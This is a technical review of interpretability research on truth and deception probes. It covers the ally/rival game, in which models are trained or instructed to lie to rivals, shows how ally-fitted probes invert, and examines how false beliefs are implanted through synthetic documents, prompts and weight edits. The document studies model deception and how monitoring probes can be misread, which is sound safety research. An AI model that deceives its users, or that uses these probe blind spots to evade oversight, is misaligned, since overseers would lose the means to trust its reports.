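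CCS, the label-free method, averaged about 0.7 in both models when Paulo and colleagues fitted it on Alice's easy questions, but only 0.54 when they fitted it on all the prompts. Adding Bob's unlabeled prompts therefore didn't help CCS identify the true answers.

Another approach is to look for unusual activations without determining which answer is true. Paulo and colleagues combined the probe scores from every layer and measured how far each example lay from Alice's easy questions. The resulting detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose later tested many such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

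### A secret bit for an ally and a rival

Bob's answers are sometimes right, so the true label and the output label agree on part of his data. Jayabahu designed a game in which the true answer and the required answer are always opposites when a rival asks.

The system prompt gives a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the other value. It answers with one letter, using a code in the user's message, such as L for 0 and K for 1. Here are the labels for two trials whose prompts differ only in the word "ally" or "rival":

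| Label | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |
| Model's actual answer | depends on the model | depends on the model |

The model answers in a code whose letters and meanings change at random on every trial. Without the code, a model telling an ally that the bit is 1 would output the token "1", and a probe could succeed by detecting that upcoming token. In the trials, the required letter's position in the alphabet had almost no correlation with the required answer (−0.05 to −0.01).

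Some of the models learned the game through rewards, while others received only a system prompt telling them to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted a logistic regression at each layer to predict the true bit from the last token of the prompt.

### Why ally trials cannot separate the two labels

Let $t$ be the true bit and $a$ the prescribed answer. On ally trials $a = t$, and on rival trials $a = 1 - t$. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted on ally trials have identical labels, so they end up with the same weights. This is the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu describes. Affirmative sentences create a similar ambiguity, because a probe fitted only on them cannot separate general truth from the polarity-sensitive direction.

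The two labels do make opposite predictions on rival trials. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one where the true bit is 0. Measured against the truth, the AUROC is

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0)$$

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so measuring the same scores against the prescribed answer swaps the two groups:

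$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0)$$

One score must be higher than the other, or they must be equal, so

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

Jayabahu confirmed this to within rounding error for 751 combinations of layer and experiment. Since the result follows from the labels alone, this only checks that the code is correct.

The identity means an AUROC of 0.006 for truth is also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. It does not determine which of the two a probe will follow on rival trials. An inverted probe could also be following the model's actual answer, and Jayabahu does not report how the probes score on trials where the model makes a mistake.

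### Adding rival trials to the fitting data

Jayabahu fitted a second set of probes on ally and rival trials together, labelling each trial with the true bit. The prescribed answer is wrong for half of these trials. This is the same fix as adding opposite-day examples. The table compares the two sets of probes at the final layer, both tested on about 150 held-out rival trials per run.

| Model | How it learned the game | False answers to rivals | True answers to allies | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
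|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (three runs) | rewards | 100% | 99.8–100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rewards | 100% | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | rewards | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction | 93.7% | 99.6% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | instruction | 79.7% | 100% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a different run | rewards | 46.5% | 100% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
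| Mistral-7B | rewards | 53.5% | 100% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that, in the first five rows, a linear probe can recover the bit perfectly from the same activations that the ally-fitted probe reads. Someone who had only the ally-fitted probe might instead conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples and the ally-fitted probes had about 350. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers of examples. However, having too few examples would normally push a probe towards 0.5, and it is hard to see how it could produce an almost perfect reversal.

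Fitting on both kinds of trial is also limited in practice because it requires examples where the model should lie and the researcher knows the truth. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no such examples.

The results by layer follow the pattern that Mallen and colleagues reported. In the rewarded Gemma models, the probes fitted on ally trials worked well through layer 16. In one of the three models, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and was zero from layer 29 through the last layer, 42. The AUROC of the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at 1.000 from layer 4 onwards.

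Probing a middle layer would therefore have avoided the inversion, but the range of safe layers can be narrow. In the rewarded Llama model that always lied to rivals, the probe fitted on ally trials reached 1.000 only at layers 10 to 13 of 32, and by layers 18 to 21 it scored zero. The end of this range could not be found from accuracy on ally trials.

### Is the better probe only the first one reversed?

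The probe fitted on both kinds of trial is unlikely to be just a reversed version of the ally-fitted probe. Reversing the ally-fitted probe would change its score on rival trials from 0.006 to 0.994, but the reversed probe would fail on ally trials, which are half of the data that the probe for both kinds was fitted on.

Nor can a probe fit both kinds of trial by adding up the prescribed answer and the user's role. Let $r$ be 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival, and let the score be $S(a,r) = \alpha a + \beta r + c$. Then

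$$S(1,0) + S(0,1) = S(0,0) + S(1,1)$$

The true bit is 1 in the two cases on the left and 0 in the two on the right. If both scores on the left were above the threshold and both on the right were below it, the sums could not be equal. To fit all the trials, the probe needs some other feature that encodes the true bit.

The two probes also differ in their weights. At the final layer of four rewarded models, the cosine similarity between the probes ranged from 0.53 to 0.59, whereas it would be −1 if one were the reverse of the other. In early layers, the two directions were nearly parallel.

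Jayabahu kept the held-out scores for rival trials but not for ally trials, so the results do not directly confirm that the second probe works on new examples of both kinds.

The bigger limitation is that the prompt states the bit outright. A probe that finds the bit at layer 4 may be detecting a copy of the words "set to 1", which any model must carry forward to answer the question. This is much weaker than showing that a model has worked out the truth and still represents it while lying.

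### Models whose probes do not invert

In the last two rows of the table, the ally-fitted probes stayed well above chance. The models in these rows gave false answers nearly 50% of the time because each gave every rival the same value, whatever the bit was. The Llama model always answered 1, so its answers were false only when the bit was 0. A single overall rate doesn't show this pattern, so Jayabahu recommends reporting false answers separately for each value of the bit.

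In these two models, the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, so a probe that tracked it would have inverted here too. A probe that tracked the model's constant answer would have scored about 0.5. The scores of 0.815 and 0.969 suggest that the ally-fitted probe mostly tracked the bit itself. Perhaps a probe can follow the prescribed answer only if the model has learned to work it out.

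How often a model lies does not reliably predict inversion. When instructed to deceive rivals, Mistral-7B lied to them every time, yet its ally-fitted probe scored 0.970. But it answered allies truthfully only 53% of the time, so it wasn't playing the game properly. Whenever a model told allies the truth on at least 98% of trials and lied to rivals on at least 99%, its ally-fitted probe at the final layer scored 0.056 or less. This is a pattern in one set of experiments, and Jayabahu does not claim that such behaviour always causes inversion.

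Mistral with the constant answer also provides a check on the letter codes. At its final layer, one probe recovered the prescribed letter with an AUROC of 0.975, and another recovered the bit with an AUROC of 1.000. The vector just before the answer therefore contains information beyond the letter the model is about to output.

Differences in how well the models played probably explain an early result in which rewards seemed to hide the truth more thoroughly than instructions do. In a version of the game without letter codes, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on the rewarded Llama-3.1-8B and at least 0.985 on the instructed one, but the instructed model lied to rivals on only 73.5% of trials. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models in which both members played perfectly, and the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on all sixteen models.

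### Refitting the probe for every prompt

A refitted probe has new weights, so its score can drop even if the prompt hasn't changed how the model represents the truth. Jayabahu tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 system prompts that told the model how to treat rivals, in different words and with different force. Jayabahu fitted a reference probe on ally trials under one prompt and froze it, then compared it under each of the other 14 prompts with a new probe fitted on that prompt's own ally trials. On rival trials, AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen probe.

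The largest gap came from the strongest wording, which demanded a lie on every request from a rival, without exception. This is the contrast mentioned earlier, in which both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. With the refitted probe alone, a firm enough instruction would have appeared to reverse the model's representation of truth.

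Differences in the model's behaviour do not explain the gap. Under two of the prompts, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. In the 12 pairs of prompts with lying rates within 5 percentage points of each other, the refitted probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's AUROCs differed by a median of 0.025 in the ten of those pairs where it had a score for both prompts.

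Perfect aliasing explains the gap, since a small change in wording can change which of many equally good directions the fit selects.

The prompts also changed the activations. From layer 16 onwards, each of the 14 prompts shifted the activations more on rival trials than on ally trials, relative to the reference prompt. These changes had little effect on how the frozen probe ranked the trials.

Long and colleagues fitted separate probes for each of the three prompts. Under all three, the probes were most accurate near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, but probes that peak at the same layer can still have different directions.

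### The same problem in deception probes

The prompts used to fit a probe matter just as much when the probe detects deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) presented factual statements as Gemma 2 9B's own replies, following a prompt that described either an honest or a deceptive person. They fitted 2,000 probes to tell which prompt was present, varying the prompts, facts, layers and tokens, and scored them on the same examples. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of prompts explained 71.0%.

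With the usual pair of prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on a test where models are pressured to contradict facts they know. Fitting it with a pair of prompts about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues chose that pair after seeing its score, so the gain is probably overstated, but it shows that a below-chance result can depend on the prompts used to fit the probe.

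These probes learn the label "the prompt asks for deception", while someone monitoring a model wants to know whether it lied. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two labels agree. Consider only trials where obeying the deceptive prompt means lying, with each trial appearing once under each prompt. If the model lies at a rate $d_h$ under the honest prompt and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, the rate of agreement is

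$$\gamma = \tfrac12\big[(1-d_h) + d_d\big]$$

In one experiment, Gemma-2-9B lied at rates of 11.1% and 86.7%, which gives 87.8% agreement. If the model always obeyed, agreement would be 100% and no test on its answers could separate the labels.

Gemma sometimes disobeyed the deceptive prompt and answered truthfully, so Jayabahu could test whether the probe scored lies above truthful answers under that same prompt. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.607 with one prompt wording held out of the fit and 0.080 with another held out. The probe therefore did not consistently track lying, even though it usually identified the kind of prompt.

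### A bit that the model has to work out

To test whether probes only find a copy of the stated bit, Jayabahu wrote prompts that never state it. In one example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Changing "fewer" to "more" or swapping the two numbers would make it 1.

The bit depends on both the position of the larger number and the direction of the rule, and no weighted sum of the two determines it. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals, probes recovered each of these facts perfectly by layer 8. Probes fitted on both ally and rival trials could not recover the bit at layer 16 but had an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24. This delay is good evidence that the probes for the bit detect something the model has computed rather than simply copying a word from the prompt.

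A direction fitted on two of the four kinds of story also worked on the other two without refitting, with AUROCs of 0.984 at layer 28 and 0.931 at the final layer. Those two kinds require the same sort of comparison as the first two, so this doesn't show that the direction would work for other kinds of inference.

Jayabahu also created a new case of aliasing by fitting a probe only on prompts with the "more" rule, where the bit always matched whether the larger number came first. The probe scored 1.000 on such prompts from layer 8, but at layers 16 and 20 it scored 0.000 when the rule changed to "fewer". The same near-perfect reversal can therefore come from a confusion unrelated to deception.

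The inferred version does not fully reproduce the main result, because no model learned through rewards to play it, in three attempts. The instructed models also played it less reliably:

| Instructed model | False answers to rivals | True answers to allies | Probe fitted on ally trials, layer 40 | Probe fitted on both, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5% | 73.3% | 0.374 | 1.000 |
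| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.9% | 86.3% | 0.285 | 1.000 |

Both probes fitted on ally trials still inverted, though much less completely than with a stated bit. Llama-3.1-8B answered allies correctly only about half the time, and its probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached only 0.87 and 0.96 in two evaluations.

A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied a direction fitted on both kinds of trial with stated bits, unchanged, to trials with inferred bits, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the rewarded Gemma model. Probes refitted on the inferred bits scored 1.000 by layer 24. The frozen score shows that the first direction doesn't transfer, but on its own it could be mistaken for evidence that the model no longer represents the bit.

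### Does the model use the direction?

Jayabahu tested whether the recovered direction affects the model's answer by adding it to the activation just before the answer. The direction came from the probe fitted on both kinds of trial. In a rewarded Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation at that layer.

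The instructed Gemma model sometimes told rivals the truth when the bit was 1, so its answers had more room to change. When different amounts of this direction were added or subtracted at layer 32, the rate of truthful answers on those trials ranged from 36.5% to 52.4%. With the direction from the ally-fitted probe, it ranged from 16.1% to 92.9%. The direction that measures truth better therefore had less influence on the answer. This would make sense if the ally-fitted direction is closer to the answer the model is about to give.

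The sign of the effect also fits this explanation. Moderate pushes towards 1 produced more answers of 1. If the model read the bit from the direction and then reversed it for rivals, they should have produced more answers of 0. However, the model might reverse the bit before layer 32, and Jayabahu concludes that these experiments cannot distinguish a truth feature that the model uses from a general push towards one answer.

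Removing the direction was also inconclusive because, although the model's answers stayed the same, a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly from what remained. Removing up to eight directions still left the bit at least partly recoverable.

Replacing the entire activation had a much larger effect. Jayabahu copied middle-layer activations from ally trials into rival trials in Gemma and Qwen models that played perfectly, and at least 95% of the answers flipped. The models clearly use something in those activations, but the copied activations include the user's role and the prescribed answer as well as the bit.

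## False claims trained into a model and false claims it is only told

In Jayabahu's game, the models' only information about the secret bit came from the prompt. Researchers can also try to make a model believe a false claim about something it has already learned, then test whether a truth probe's score for that claim changes accordingly. The claim stays false whether or not the model believes it. The table shows how the claim's score should change, depending on which of three labels the probe reads.

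| What the probe reads | The prompt states the claim | Training teaches the claim, but the model drops it when challenged | Training teaches the claim, and the model defends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the world | no change | no change | no change |
| Model belief | little change, unless the prompt persuades the model | little change | rises |
| Asserted label | rises | no change if the test prompt omits the claim | no change if the test prompt omits the claim |

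### Documents, weight edits and prompts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They grouped the claims by plausibility. Egregious claims contradict basic knowledge (for example, that gravity follows an inverse cube law). Subtle claims take some expertise to reject (for example, that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air). The rest concern events shortly before or after the model's training data ends. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

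For prompting, Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, then kept the most effective one. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes a model's MLP weights to link a subject to a new object, such as cake baking to 450°F instead of 350°F. They had to break each description into many short statements that each link a subject to an object.

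In synthetic document training, a language model writes articles, textbook passages and other texts that take the claim for granted. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on 40,000 such documents per claim, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Each document began with a special tag, which made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

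### Which claims survive a challenge

To measure the depth of a belief, Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the model used the claim without being asked about it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and document-trained models usually passed these tests, except on some egregious claims, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed.

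The methods differed more when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had recently learned something false, asked them to find errors in text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against them over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while document-trained models mostly defended it. Egregious claims were again the exception. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

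Training on documents doesn't always affect a model this broadly. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the attitude a model expressed in directly related answers but not its behaviour on other tasks.

Defending a claim doesn't prove belief either. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM* argues that current tests cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is pretending to. Slocum and colleagues partly answer this. They trained a model on conversations whose system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend otherwise. Without that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim, so at least this kind of pretence doesn't persist the way claims learned from document training do.

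### The standard probe moves in both cases

Slocum and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe to each altered model, using 200 true and false answers to two-option questions about the categories of real companies, artists, plants and so on. The probe read the last token of the assistant's answer. The researchers then applied it to questions that offered the implanted answer and the correct one, and counted how often it classified the implanted answer as true and the correct answer as false. A general rise in scores could not produce this result, because the two answers must fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

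The probe classified the implanted claims as true at high rates after both prompting and document training, except for the most egregious claims. It was therefore not tracking whether claims are actually true, which neither prompting nor training can change. If it tracked the model's beliefs, that would explain the result for document training, but not easily the result for prompting, because the prompted models abandoned the claims so readily. If it tracked the asserted label, that would explain only the prompting result, because nothing in the trained models' test prompts asserted the claims.

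The probe may be reading the answer the model is about to give, or how likely that answer is, which would explain both results. Prompted and document-trained models would both choose the implanted option, and the probe reads the token that contains that choice. When Slocum and colleagues warned the models that they had learned something false, the probe's readings fell more for prompted claims than for trained ones. This pattern matches the models' behaviour and could reflect a difference in belief, but the warning also changes which answer the model should give.

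### Probes fitted to catch implanted claims

Even if a standard probe scores an implanted false claim as true, other information in the activations may still distinguish it from a true one. To look for such a signal, Slocum and colleagues trained 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects that they had not trained on. They fitted each "adversarial probe", as they call it, on 59 of the 60 subjects, labelling statements by their real truth value, and tested it on the one left out.

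These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all five about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. The test shows only that no direction learned from the other subjects separates the missed claims from genuine knowledge. A direction specific to one claim still might, so the test doesn't establish Slocum and colleagues' broader conclusion that the missed claims are linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. For events after the training data ended, the model also had no stored truth for a probe to find.

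Where the probes succeeded, they may have detected the training method rather than disbelief. Including implanted true claims guards against a probe that only recognises synthetic text, and when Slocum and colleagues left them out, the probes caught more of the false claims. But even with the true claims included, a similar probe relied partly on features that distinguish the normal from the surprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web text does, so a claim could stand out because of how the documents presented it.

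### The same prompt in trained and untrained models

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put the same false claim in the system prompts of Qwen3-8B and a copy trained on documents about that claim. This separates the effects of training from those of the prompt, because a probe that detected only the prompt's assertion would give the same result for both models.

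They used a Jacobian lens, which refines the logit lens by first using a fitted linear map to convert a middle layer's activations into the last layer's form. They decoded the top ten tokens at the end of the claim, before any question, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model averaged 0.534 such words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. Models trained on the claim being tested averaged 0.006, and models trained on other claims averaged 0.324.

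So the untrained model represents a false claim as false when it reads the prompt, even though Slocum and colleagues' probe, on a different model, classified prompted claims as true when the model answered. A model could well represent a claim as false while reading and then give the answer the prompt calls for.

The lens is not a truth probe, and a low count doesn't establish belief. Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model on documents about roughly a thousand claims, with each document preceded by a tag stating its claim, so that the model would accept whatever the tag contained. For new false claims in the tag, the model's count fell to 0.013. After two rebuttals, it still defended such claims in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. But the count did not predict which claims it defended (a correlation of 0.03), and the training also cut the count for false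 statements outside the tag from 1.74 to about 0.3. Some of the drop may therefore have happened because the model had stopped flagging falsehoods in system prompts.

### Models that speak as people of the past

A model given a role can express false beliefs that the role's description never states. Sturgeon and colleagues used 15 characters, ten historical figures such as Darwin and five invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they compared falsehoods that people of the time believed with falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. All of these claims are false, so a difference between the two groups must come from something other than whether the claims are true.

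They induced the roles in four ways. One was a system prompt describing the character, and another was a list of up to 32 first-person biographical questions and answers that never named the character. The other two methods changed the model's weights. One fine-tuned the model on 300 replies in character. The other, Open Character Training, is more thorough. It starts from a written account of the character's worldview, trains the model to prefer replies that fit it, and then trains the model on the character's descriptions of itself.

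The comparison was with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. These models had no historical role, so the test claims were different. The largest changes were on claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible.

To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled each probe score $s$ using the average scores of ordinary true and false statements, $m_T$ and $m_F$:

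$$c = \frac{s - m_F}{m_T - m_F}$$

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. On average, ordinary falsehoods score 0 and ordinary truths score 1. The lift is the average change in $c$ from the original model. For models with changed weights, the probe was refitted first. The first column of numbers uses raw scores at layer 56.

| Method | Rise in score of era-believed falsehoods relative to other falsehoods | Lift | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
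|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.86 | – | – | – |
| 32 biographical answers | 0.46 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on replies | 0.93 | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.56 | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | – | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rise in the first column is relative. At layer 30, under the system prompt, the scores of era-believed falsehoods fell by 0.91 while those of other falsehoods fell by 1.88, so the probe did not come to read the era-believed falsehoods as true. The scores of true statements fell too. Some of the relative rise is also unrelated to the character. In a version of the biographical test, the matched facts produced a rise of 0.88, but facts about other characters produced a rise of 0.67 and neutral encyclopedia facts a rise of 0.33. In Qwen 3 8B, only the matched facts produced a rise.

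Fine-tuning on replies gives the best example of a model adopting a role without much belief. The models identified themselves as the character 98% of the time, but the lift in probe scores was tiny, and they defended falsehoods believed in the character's era far less often than truths the character would have accepted (14% against 65%). A probe that followed whatever the character would say should have shown a much larger lift.

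The intermediate lift for Open Character Training is less certain. Sturgeon and colleagues also describe the 0.124 as a difference between the two groups of falsehoods at layer 30, which isn't the same measure as the other lifts. At that layer, their plain-text probe separated chat-formatted truths from falsehoods no better than chance. At layer 56, where the probe worked well, the difference was 0.201. The models' behaviour supports a real change, since they also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

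### Does emergent misalignment change beliefs?

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes its worldview. Probe scores rose more in the emergently misaligned models than in character models trained on the same number of examples, so the amount of training does not explain the difference. Scores for neutral claims hardly changed, so the probe was not simply scoring every claim higher.

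The comparison of lifts remains rough, because a claim about an atrocity and a claim about the aether may differ in many ways besides how much the model believes them. The rescaling could also inflate a lift. If a group of claims were 1 point above ordinary falsehoods and training cut the distance between truths and falsehoods from 10 points to 5, $c$ would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 even though the claims had not moved relative to ordinary falsehoods.

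Sturgeon and colleagues also cite how far training rotated the truth direction. The cosine between the original and refitted directions was about 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after Open Character Training. Open Character Training rotated the direction further but had the smaller lift, so rotation is a poor measure of how much a model's beliefs have changed.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) links misalignment to beliefs that survive training. It fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to assert false claims and measured the margin by which a truthfulness probe still scored the true version of each claim above the false one. Every fine-tuned model gave the false answer, but those with larger margins were more misaligned on two sets of questions ($r$ = 0.96 and 0.77). This pattern would be hard to explain if the probe merely copied the models' answers. However, learning a less plausible claim may require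 larger weight changes, which could themselves cause misalignment.

### What a character would say, and what is true

The rise for era-believed falsehoods could occur because the truth probe reads what the character would endorse. To test this, Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a separate probe to distinguish era-believed falsehoods from other falsehoods. Its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction, so the two are nearly orthogonal.

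This is evidence that the truth probe is not just an endorsement probe, but endorsement could still affect truth scores. Two random directions in a space of this size would also be nearly orthogonal, and Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine can miss a strong relation between two probes' scores. If $\delta$ is the average difference between the two groups of falsehoods, their average scores on the truth probe $w$ differ by $w^\top\delta$. A logistic regression fitted to the groups need not point along $\delta$, so $w$ can be orthogonal to the fitted direction while $w^\top\delta$ is well above zero.

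The results also help explain why prompts affected the probe so much more in Slocum and colleagues' experiment on the same model. Their prompts contained arguments for the claim itself, whereas a character prompt only identifies the speaker. This difference suggests that the asserted label, or the answer it leads to, caused the larger effect.

### Likelihood moves together with belief

These results don't separate belief from text likelihood. Training a model on forty thousand documents stating that cakes bake at 450°F makes that sentence more probable, whether or not the model comes to believe it. Stating the claim in a prompt does the same for the length of the conversation. A likelihood probe would therefore give higher scores in every column of the first table, much as the standard probe did.

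Role-play has the same problem. Sturgeon and colleagues' warning about coherence and likelihood applies particularly to era-believed claims, because these are falsehoods that sound plausible and differ from the plain facts used to fit the probes. After fine-tuning on replies, they averaged 0.43 on the rescaled measure. Subtracting the lift of 0.05 gives about 0.38 before the model took on any role, which is already more than a third of the way from ordinary falsehoods to ordinary truths. The model has probably seen many of these claims in old books, or in modern ones that discuss old errors.

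Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to the false option in a two-option question predicted how well document training worked, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most behavioural tests. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility predicted it less well. This suggests that likelihood matters, but the probability of an answer is also a common measure of belief, so the result can't separate the effect of likelihood from the effect of belief.

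Slocum and colleagues' variations on the training data are more informative. Adding a notice to every document that its contents were false hardly weakened the model's apparent belief in the more plausible claims, even though the model could recognise such documents as false when asked. Repetition seems to have mattered more than whether the text endorsed the claim. But repetition was not enough in the conversations that included an instruction to pretend. The model may have learned that the claim was probable only after that instruction. Slocum and colleagues tested these variants by behaviour, and probing them would show whether probe scores follow the model's willingness to assert the claim.

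Training a model on documents that assert a false claim can also make it more likely to call unrelated, invented things real. When Sutradhar and Roger asked whether invented minerals, rivers and companies were real, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008. In models trained on documents about a single false claim, the average was 0.343, while the probability for real things stayed at about 0.95. Researchers therefore need to compare a rise in an implanted claim's score with the scores of unrelated falsehoods, as well as with the claim's own score before training.

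Negation would test more directly whether a probe tracks likelihood, as it did for the sentence about Paris. A model that believes the cake documents it was trained on should treat "The standard temperature for baking cakes is not 450°F" as false, even though the documents have made "450°F" a more familiar ending. Training should therefore lower a belief probe's score for that sentence and raise the score of a probe that follows the association between cakes and 450°F.
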